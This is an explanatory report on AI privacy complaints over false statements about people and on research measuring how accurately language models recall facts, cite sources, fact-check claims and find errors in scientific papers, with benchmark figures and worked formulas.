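People who investigate research, in cases like the ghostwritten glyphosate review, have legitimate reasons to trace who wrote a paper, who paid for it and where else the same names appear. The steps look much like those for compiling a file on somebody.

Both sides can accept that the skill is the same and still disagree about who gains most from it. A reporter's AI agent can search public information, while a government or a large company can also search the phone records, purchases and messages that only it holds. On Schneier's account, this data was already stored, so AI that makes it easier to understand helps most those who have stored the most. But powerful institutions could always afford investigators and a lone reporter or volunteer could not, so the newcomers may well gain more from searching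 public records, though that doesn't help people whose messages are stored on a company's servers.

### False statements about people

The last reply is that an inaccurate model harms privacy too. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Norway also applies the law, and a Norwegian case became the best-known test of how the accuracy rule applies to chatbots.

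Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of that was true, but the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town were correct. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him in March 2025, and in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) he says his greatest fear is that somebody could read the story and believe it. Reporters could not reproduce the false story with ChatGPT or four rival chatbots, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. Without the full chat history, they could not rule out that his earlier prompts had influenced the answer. Noyb maintains that ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off and that ChatGPT gave the same response on other accounts.

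ChatGPT had stopped giving the false answer by the time of the complaint. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the case concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained web search, which improves accuracy. Even noyb agrees that web search ended the murder story, because ChatGPT now searches the internet when somebody asks who a person is. The change that protected Holmen from a false accusation therefore relies on looking people up, which is what critics of surveillance fear.

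More accurate answers do not settle every complaint of this kind. In 2024 noyb complained about a public figure's wrong date of birth, and OpenAI replied that it could block the date in answers to certain prompts but could not correct it. OpenAI now accepts requests for correction and considers them in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models." Lawyers also disagree about whether the model itself contains the false fact. According to noyb, the fact may remain in the model after the answers have improved, and the law covers it there too. According to IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm*, the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark hold that language models do not contain personal data. An invented statement in an answer may not count as personal data either if it reads as fiction, a question Jansen discusses in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

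No European regulator has settled the matter. In 2024, Italy's data protection authority found that OpenAI had broken the accuracy rule, among others, and fined it €15 million (Chiara, 2025). The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged violations, according to Advant Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). The Italian decision had been the only final one in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period. In October 2026, Holmen's complaint was still pending with Ireland's regulator, which oversees OpenAI for the EU.

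As models improve, false stories like the one about Holmen should become rarer, which is a gain for privacy. But readers will be more inclined to believe the false stories that remain, and greater accuracy does not protect people from having true secrets revealed.

### Three questions to settle

A provider's access to researchers' work depends on how long it keeps what they type and upload, who may read it and which contract applies. Opting out of training does not settle these questions. In December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that it had been questioning technology companies about AI agents and model training (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026).

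The claim that practical obscurity is gone depends on how much agents can find out about people who are careful about what they post, how often the agents name the wrong person, and whether refusals stop determined users.

Civil rights groups and Democratic members of Congress warn that language models let a government conduct surveillance at a new scale and speed, according to The Spokesman-Review. Universities, journals and employers can also use the models to examine far more of people's writing than their staff could ever read. Whether institutions may act on what a checker reports depends partly on the law and partly on how often the checker is wrong about the people it flags.

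## How accurate models are at facts, sources and literature searches

Language models have become better at recalling facts, finding sources and checking claims, but at different rates. The longest series of measurements covers whether the works that models cite exist, which is the simplest thing to check.

### Counting invented references

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit. They searched for all 636 references in Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogs and publishers' websites. Before calling an article fabricated, they browsed the journal issue where it should have appeared. GPT-3.5 had invented 55 percent of its 222 references, and GPT-4 18 percent of its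 414.

The invented articles looked convincing, since 98 percent of them named a real journal. Mistakes such as a wrong year or page number appeared in 43 percent of GPT-3.5's references to real works and 24 percent of GPT-4's. That leaves about 26 percent of all GPT-3.5's references both real and free of such mistakes, compared with 62 percent of GPT-4's.

Other early results varied widely. Walters and Wilder list six previous studies in which ChatGPT invented between 17 and 94 percent of its references, and 51 percent of the 732 references overall. In 2024, Chelli and colleagues asked chatbots to find studies for systematic reviews, which collect all the research on a question. GPT-3.5 invented 39.6 percent of its references, GPT-4 invented 28.6 percent, and Google's Bard invented 91.4 percent.

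Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, ran a similar test in February and March 2026. They turned 70 recommendations from American guidelines on bone and joint care into questions, and five medical students each put all 70 to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-5. The 350 answers contained 2,736 references, of which 7.13 percent were fabricated and 49 percent were correct in every detail. Only 28 of the 350 answers had a reference list with no mistakes.

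The students used stricter criteria than Walters and Wilder, so their 49 percent does not necessarily show a decline from GPT-4's 62 percent. They compared seven details of each reference with the record in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature. One was the PubMed identification number, which was wrong in 37 percent of the references and which Walters and Wilder did not check. The students also counted a reference as fabricated if PubMed did not list the work, so they could have counted a real book as fabricated. An earlier study had found 7.9 percent for GPT-4o mini on one of the same guidelines, but Bernstein and colleagues warn against reading their own figure as an improvement on it. ChatGPT could search the web during their test, but nobody recorded when it did.

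Tools that answer from a collection of real papers have an advantage in giving real references. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026), two reviewers checked the references that five systems gave when answering questions about surgery for hypospadias, a birth defect. All 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for doctors, were real. DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39, and ChatGPT running GPT-4o invented 5 of its 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none, but 34 of its 40 references mentioned a guideline too vaguely for a reader to look it up. A model can therefore score well on a count of invented references by citing sources vaguely.

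### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes such inventions to both stages of a model's training. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

In the first stage, pretraining, software fits the model to a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns it. Birthdays follow none, and a model that has not seen a person's birthday can only guess. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors that result. They turn the model into a judge, which accepts a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and consider how often this judge errs on an even mix of true and false statements. Then, in simplified form,

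share of the model's statements that are false ≥ 2 × the judge's error rate − (number of true statements ÷ number of plausible false ones) − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this gap is small after pretraining.

If the training text never mentions a person, the judge can do no better than a coin toss on that person's birthday, so its error rate is one half. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. Leaving δ aside, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, so at least 99.7 percent of the model's answers about such birthdays will be false, about the same rate as guessing dates at random.

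For facts like birthdays, a freshly pretrained model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least 20 percent of them. The same applies to the volume and page numbers of a little-cited paper. Bernstein and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT seemed to cite well-known studies with distinctive titles more accurately, but sometimes blended the titles of similar papers into one.

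A chatbot may still fail to recognize what it has made up. The judge in the proof uses the model's probabilities directly, whereas a user who asks "Is this citation correct?" only gets more generated text. Several studies that Walters and Wilder reviewed found that ChatGPT often answered that question wrongly.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model that guesses a birthday has one chance in 365 of scoring, while a model that declines has none. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs w points. Guessing then pays only if the chance of being right is greater than

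w ÷ (1 + w)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always raises a model's expected score. With a penalty of one point, guessing raises the score only when the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right, and with a penalty of nine points, only when it is more than 90 percent likely.

OpenAI's 2025 blog post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. A ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI wants the best-known benchmarks to deduct points for wrong answers, arguing that a few hallucination tests cannot outweigh hundreds of benchmarks that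 reward guessing.

The same figures show the limits of this explanation. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking-mini to decline half the questions even though the main rankings still did not penalize wrong answers. A company can evidently make its models more cautious before the benchmarks change, if it accepts a slightly lower score.

### Facts from memory

Some benchmarks penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, is designed to measure both a model's knowledge and its ability to recognize gaps in that knowledge. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Its main result is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a guess improves a model's expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong.

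Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to get right, and gives the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. Someone reading a model's answers needs a different figure, the share of the given answers that are wrong. The table compares these measures, using OpenAI's SimpleQA figures in the first two rows and an invented example in the last.

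| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | −51 | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | −4 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% | 67 | about 13% |
| Invented cautious model | 20% | 4% | 76% | 5% | 16 | 17% |

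In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the most right answers, 79 percent, and the best net score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21 percent of questions it didn't get right, was therefore about 57 percent, though rounding in the published figures could put it anywhere between 51 and 63. The invented cautious model has a far lower rate, but only because it declines most questions. When it does answer, it is wrong slightly more often than Claude Fable 5.2.

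Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that can store far less knowledge than large ones, came next with 8 percent, probably because it often declines to answer. OpenAI similarly points out that a model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in the language, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident it should be in its answer.

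Recall has improved quickly. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the original question set with 57 percent right. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the 79 percent comes from a harder test. The company also keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so the models did not gain from having seen the public ones. Extra computing time mattered little, as Claude Fable 5.2 got 77 percent right at its third-highest setting.

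Scores have risen even more steeply on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Phan and colleagues, who introduced it in January 2025, reported a best score of 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model could use tools, which the models of early 2025 could not, so the rise reflects both better models and access to tools. Many of the questions also require reasoning more than recall. A revised set, HLE-Diamond, splits its 1,000 questions evenly between the two.

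### Claims that somebody has already checked

Fact-checking is harder to score than question answering because someone has to decide the correct verdict for each claim. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used verdicts from PolitiFact, which rates political claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (false and ridiculous). The study gave more than 6,000 of these claims to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek and compared their ratings with PolitiFact's.

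The models had different kinds of help. Some could search the web. In another condition, software searched a database of PolitiFact's articles and gave the model summaries of the six that best matched the claim. The table shows how often three of the models gave the same rating as PolitiFact.

| Model | Memory only | Web search | PolitiFact summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
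| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |

Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, helped much less. It cannot supply facts the model doesn't know, such as what a senator said in 2013. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 matched PolitiFact on 42 percent of the claims, against 27 percent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek's reasoning model matched on 31 percent, against 26 percent for its ordinary model, and Google's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

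Web search made a large difference for OpenAI's models and none for Google's. Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never cited a page, even with search switched on, and linked to one in only 14 of more than 6,000 answers. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that search ability varies between models, depending on what a model types into the search engine, which results it picks and how it uses them.

The high scores are less impressive than they look because the models often had access to PolitiFact's verdicts. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46 percent of its answers. Models given six summaries had even more help, since each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the right summary was among the six in 98 percent of cases. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models lack the right information more than the ability to reason about it, but their experiment cannot separate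 the two, because a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict. Summaries without the verdicts would have been a better test.

Some of the disagreements hardly matter, because whether a false claim is also ridiculous is partly a matter of taste. Even with search and summaries, GPT-4o agreed with only 64 percent of the "Pants on Fire" ratings, compared with 98 percent of the "False" ones. In an earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 reached nearly 70 percent when it only had to choose between true and false.

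A more serious weakness was that the models seldom used the label "Not Enough Information" when it applied. DeVerna and colleagues found that the models often gave a verdict even when the database search had failed to retrieve the right article. When the models did choose the label, the search had often retrieved the right article.

OpenAI's models with search also tended to cite outlets with left-leaning audiences and high reliability ratings, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. DeVerna and colleagues could not determine whether the models, the search engine or the supply of reliable reporting caused this pattern. It could still lead conservative readers to distrust such a tool.

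All 15 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Given the gains on AA-Omniscience since then, the "memory only" scores would be higher now. Claude 4.5 Opus's scores on the FACTS benchmarks showed that the difference between memory and search lasted into the next generation of models. But a better model with search would find more of PolitiFact's own articles, so repeating the test on the same claims would not show whether it can judge a claim that nobody has checked.

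### Finding and reading papers

A literature search can be valuable even if the searcher adds no new idea. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many readers understood this to mean new mathematics, but OpenAI's researchers had used the model to look for existing papers on the problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that records which of Erdős's hundreds of problems remain open, called the announcement a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

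AI systems have since solved open problems themselves, so the episode matters mainly as evidence about search. GPT-5 had found papers that a specialist who kept a list of these problems did not know about. A mathematician can read a paper to confirm that it solves a problem, but it is much harder to tell what a search has missed, because nobody knows how many of the problems still on the list have published solutions.

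After finding a paper, a model still has to read it correctly. In *VerifiedLab*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2026) had 18 models read 100 papers on perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon cells. For the best cell in each paper, each model filled in a form with 97 fields, such as the order of the layers, the ingredients and the efficiency. Experts had filled in the same forms. Where a paper did not give a value, the right entry was a blank, so leaving every field blank would have scored 36.4 percent.

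The two models with openly available weights left many fields blank and scored close to that floor. For most of the 16 proprietary models, the most common error was instead a plausible but wrong value. When a paper described how long a cell had lasted, they often invented a test condition the paper had not specified. A reader who sees a blank knows to look the value up, but nothing in the table shows that a number is wrong.

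The models were good at copying a number that a paper states once, but worse at working out which cell, layer or processing step a number belonged to. Stronger models did better in every category, but nearly the same fields were hardest for all of them. Detailed written instructions raised every model's overall score but lowered scores on some fields. Yao and colleagues then used GPT-5 mini to build a database from 10,258 papers. The model seldom missed information that was there, and its usual error was again a wrong value. The researchers excluded the data on how long cells last, the least reliable category, from their own analyses.

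The researchers also tested models as checkers that compared a filled-in value with the experts' entry. When given written rules on which chemical names, units and abbreviations mean the same thing, three proprietary models came within a few decisions per thousand of the experts. The rules did not help two smaller open models, which mostly erred by accepting wrong values. The results come from one branch of materials science, and OpenAI's o3 did the scoring, although the researchers had first compared its decisions with the experts'.

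### Invented references in print

Published papers contain far fewer invented references than chatbots' answers, presumably because most authors check what they cite or don't get their references from a chatbot. But the rate is rising. For a letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used AI to examine almost 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 cited a work that did not exist in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Of the 97.1 million references the team checked, 4,046 were invented, and these appeared in 2,810 papers, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*.

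In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated a much larger number. They searched for the titles of 111 million references in databases of scholarly works and in Google Scholar. The references came from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, and from a sample of the journal articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the excess over the failure rate from before ChatGPT. By August 2025, this excess was 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts papers in the social sciences and law. If the trend lasted until December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

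For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz's team found there in more than three years. This is partly because Topaz's team left out references without a PubMed identification number, which an invented reference may well lack. According to Practical Neurology, the team also estimated how many of the references it flagged were really invented, but not how many it had missed. Its count is therefore a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' figure depends on the baseline staying constant. If authors began to cite more reports and web pages that no database lists, some of the references counted as invented would be real, although the researchers tried to filter such sources out. Both teams found the steepest rise from mid-2024 onward.

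Invented references also appear in papers by specialists in language technology. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading conferences in the field in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, and half of these were from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

An invented reference may closely resemble a real one. Naddaf and Quill report in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, was notified that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognize the title, which resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Such close resemblances make it difficult to count invented references automatically. For *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), researchers searched papers on computing education for invented references and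 found 464 candidates, but after checking by hand they were sure of only 30. Seventeen of these came from the 2026 proceedings of one conference, up from three the year before.

### Why better models have not ended the problem

Three things determine how many invented references reach print:

invented references in print = references that authors take from AI × share that the AI invents × share that nobody catches

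Better models invent a smaller share of the references they supply, but the share of references that authors take from AI can grow faster than the invention rate falls. Suppose that in 2023 authors took 1 percent of their references from AI, which invented a third of them, and that in 2026 they took 20 percent, of which it invented 5 percent. Before any checking, the invented share of all references would have tripled, from 0.33 to 1 percent, even though the AI's invention rate had fallen more than sixfold.

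Those numbers are made up, but Zhao and colleagues found the pattern we would expect if AI use were driving the increase. Invented references are more common in fields where authors write more with AI, and in papers whose abstracts show more signs of it. The steep rise began about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this was when AI tools started to search the web and compile reference lists on their own, so better tools may have contributed to the problem by encouraging authors to delegate more. Published papers also lag behind the models, so a paper from early 2026 may contain a reference list that an author compiled with a 2024 model, perhaps a free version without search.

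Papers with invented references tend to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last-named authors had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers, but have since increased their output faster than others. Most of these papers have only a few invented references among many real ones, so the papers as a whole don't look suspicious.

Few invented references are caught before publication. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of the nonexistent references in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 preprints from bioRxiv, a server for biology, and found that 85 percent of the invented references remained in the published journal versions. According to The Decoder, arXiv now threatens a one-year ban for authors who leave such references in their manuscripts. Topaz's team wants journals to check references automatically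 before peer review, which is feasible because a computer can look up a title in a database within seconds.

That check may become less reliable, though. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work once other papers cite it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that lead to no real publication. Their method accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. An invented title that spread to several reference lists would pass, which is another reason to think they undercounted.

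Invented references also tend to credit people who are already well known. When the named authors exist, they have published 69 percent more papers than authors named in comparable real references. The real references in papers that contain invented ones similarly favor well-known authors. If AI suggests these too, its effect on who gets credit extends well beyond invented references.

Looking up a cited paper's title does not show whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues consider citations of real papers that don't support the claim more common than invented references and much harder to detect. Mocan and colleagues built a prototype to detect them, but it still gets many verdicts wrong.

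### A test on fresh claims

To settle how well models check facts, researchers would need claims so new that neither the training text nor the web contains a verdict on them. Human fact-checkers could rate the claims after the models have answered, without seeing those answers. Each model would judge every claim both with and without search, and could decline to answer. Researchers would report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, because a wrong answer could do more harm to a patient looking up a drug dose than to someone settling a bet.

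Each existing test does part of this. AA-Omniscience counts refusals, but its questions have settled answers. DeVerna and colleagues let models decline, but PolitiFact's verdicts were already online. Bernstein and colleagues asked ChatGPT every question five times, which matters because its answers vary, but they could not see exactly which version they were using. A useful test would also have to be repeated every few months, since companies replace their models that often.

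The test would also need more claims. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a model that is wrong 2 percent of the time from one that is wrong 3 percent of the time takes about 3,800 claims for each model, or fewer if both judge the same claims. PolitiFact rated about 24,600 claims between 2007 and October 2024, or roughly 1,400 a year. A test would therefore have to pool claims from several fact-checking organizations, or add statements from newly published papers that people have checked against their sources.

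## Whether models find the real errors in papers

Finding a flaw in a proof, table or experiment is harder than looking up a reference, because the author missed it and usually the reviewers did too. To measure how often models find such flaws, researchers need papers with known errors. They can collect papers that turned out to be wrong, or plant errors in papers that look sound. Natural errors are the ones that matter in practice, but they are discovered slowly and few authors admit them. Planted errors are easy to produce, and the researchers know where each one is. But planted errors have not survived an author's proofreading and a referee's review, so they may be easier to find than natural ones.

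### Errors that authors had admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., May 2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from real errors in papers. The researchers drew on preprints that authors had withdrawn and on PubPeer, where readers post criticisms of published papers. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could see it without outside data. From about 27,000 candidates, they ended up with 83 papers containing 91 errors. Thirty-seven were faulty equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated or manipulated images, and most of the rest were numbers that disagreed between the text, tables and figures.

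Each model received the full text and images of a paper and had to list every error with its location. A reported error counted as correct only if it matched an acknowledged one. Averaged over eight runs, OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1 percent and a precision of 6.1 percent, or about 19 of the 91 errors among roughly 300 it reported. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with a recall of 10.1 percent and a precision of 3.1 percent.

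Results also varied from run to run. Given four attempts at each paper, o3 found 37.8 percent of the errors at least once, including 62.6 percent of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

Specialists then read some of the errors the models had reported. One mathematics paper had been withdrawn by its authors because of a gap in the proofs of two theorems, but o3 and Gemini both criticized only the section that the gap did not affect. In a materials science paper, o3 made a mistake that a student might also make. It reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but one was for the acid before mixing and the other was for the final mixture.

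SPOT's weak point is that it assumes its 83 papers contain no errors beyond the 91 it lists. Gemini flagged a surface area given in square centimeters that should have been in square meters. This was almost certainly a real error, but SPOT counted it as a false alarm. Son and colleagues think such cases are rare because they saw only that one in the papers their specialists examined, but the specialists examined only a few.

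FLAWS, a benchmark that Xi and colleagues published in November 2025, used planted errors instead. OpenAI's GPT-5 found 39.1 percent of them within its ten best guesses. This score doesn't measure how many of the other guesses were wrong, and someone has to read those too.

### How many errors published papers contain

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, December 2025) used an AI checker to estimate how many mistakes published AI research contains. The researchers sampled 2,500 papers from two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. GPT-5 read each paper and listed objective mistakes such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. A second pass of GPT-5 tried to remove false alarms and marked the mistakes that might change a result or mislead a reader. The researchers told GPT-5 to ignore writing quality, novelty and the choice of experiments in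 both passes.

| Venue | Flagged mistakes per paper, first year | Flagged mistakes per paper, 2025 | Papers with a possibly serious mistake, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2 percent of the papers. Most of these mistakes are small, but some are serious. One paper reported that a dataset had 30 million pairs of examples, when it has about 0.3 million. One invalid step in another paper undermined three of its four main theoretical results.

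Team members reviewed all 316 possible errors that the checker flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 percent. Many of the false alarms came from the software that converted the papers into text. In one case it dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged a formula that was correct in the original. To measure recall, the team planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that its members had helped write, and the checker found 60 percent of them.

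These two figures allow a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes:

real mistakes per paper = flags per paper × precision ÷ recall = 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5

This estimate is right only if natural mistakes are as easy to find as the planted ones. If they are harder to find, the real number is higher.

The precision figure is uncertain because the people judging the flags had built the checker. All 60 papers also had at least one flag that the checker considered possibly serious, so its flags on other papers may be more or less reliable. Newer papers often include their appendices, which gives the checker more text to find fault with, but the team still found an increase over the years when it counted only the first ten pages of the NeurIPS papers. The increase could still come from the checker reading recent papers better than old ones.

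The gap between Bianchi and colleagues' 83 percent and SPOT's 6 percent overstates the difference between the models, because the two studies count correct flags differently. Bianchi and colleagues count a misplaced minus sign that changes nothing else in the paper as a correct flag, while SPOT counts it as a false alarm unless the paper's authors had acknowledged it. SPOT's rule would be more useful to an editor who wants to know whether a paper's conclusions hold, while an author polishing a draft would prefer Bianchi and colleagues' rule.

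The definition of an error also affects error rates. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) ran an automated check on about 37,000 mathematics papers and reported error rates of 9.6 percent in numerical analysis and 6.5 percent in geometric topology. These rates are far below the 99.2 percent for AI papers, and it is hard to believe that the difference is mainly due to how careful the researchers are.

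### Psychology papers with missing sentences

The 2026 tests used stronger models. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers. The models caught his first batch too easily, so he made harder errors, partly by deleting text. For example, he removed the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

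OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors, at about 30 cents a paper. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 57 at about $50 a paper, and its rival Reviewer3 caught 30. There were seven errors that no system caught, and all seven were deletions. One paper, for instance, was missing its statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked, so a careful referee would ask about it.

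Litvak points to earlier research in which models struggled to spot deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited document. A reader can notice a contradiction from the two conflicting passages alone, but to notice an omission they need to know what a paper of that kind normally contains and see what is missing.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, so more than 400 did not match any error he had planted. Some of these will be right, since the original papers had faults of their own. He says that models also report illogical or invented errors when he runs many papers through them. He checked only a sample of his 100 planted errors by hand.

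### Clinical trials and the 99 percent score

The highest scores come from medicine. In October 2026 a group led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint that tested 15 models on reports of clinical research. On average the models found between 53 and 99 percent of the methodological errors, while human reviewers found about 27 percent, according to Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a report on the Russian science site N + 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 99 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 94 percent and its GPT-6 Luna 86 percent.

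Rust's group used two sets of manuscripts. The first came from an earlier study in which 607 human reviewers looked for the errors. Those manuscripts, or discussions of them, may have been in the models' training data, so the group added a second set, made up of randomized trials published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error. In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random which patients receive the treatment, and typical errors concern how they did this or how they measured the effect.

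Гоменюк gives no false alarm rate, which makes the 99 percent hard to interpret. There are only 14 types of error, so a reviewer who made the same 14 complaints about every trial would catch every error. A strong model is probably much more selective than that, but recall alone cannot show it.

The scoring could also be biased, because the top scorer is an Anthropic model and so are the two judges, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The judges did not know who had written each review, and they compared it with a fixed answer key, which limited their discretion. But they still had to decide whether a vaguely worded objection counted as finding the error, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* cites research showing that models can recognize their own writing and favor it. Such a preference could perhaps explain the five points between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but not plausibly the gap between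 either of them and 27 percent.

Гоменюк would welcome such a tool and compares it to a spell-checker, but cautions that an error in a trial report does not prove that the trial itself went wrong. The researchers may have done the right thing and described it badly.

### Large gaps between models

*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, from November 2026, gives more information about differences between systems, and it counts false alarms. The researchers took 15 astrophysics preprints posted on one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints posted on one day in July. Every model in the test was trained before those days, so none could have seen the papers. The researchers had a model plant up to 12 errors per paper, spread over three copies, for a total of 357. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or the general argument, and each kind came in a subtle, a clear and a blatant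 version. For example, a subtle numerical error was a difference in the second decimal between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one was a set of percentages adding up to more than 100.

The researchers then ran 12 reviewing systems. Some got a one-sentence request to write a referee report, and others got 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. The table shows the share of planted errors that the main systems found.

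| System | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent with tools | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | | 70.6% | | 76.7% |

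With the short request, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Long instructions narrowed the gap by helping the weaker models most. Two small models that other researchers had trained on reviewing found less than 3 percent of the errors in either field, so the skill apparently depends more on general ability than on practice with reviews. Newer models have replaced all of these, so an editor choosing a checker would have to run the comparison again.

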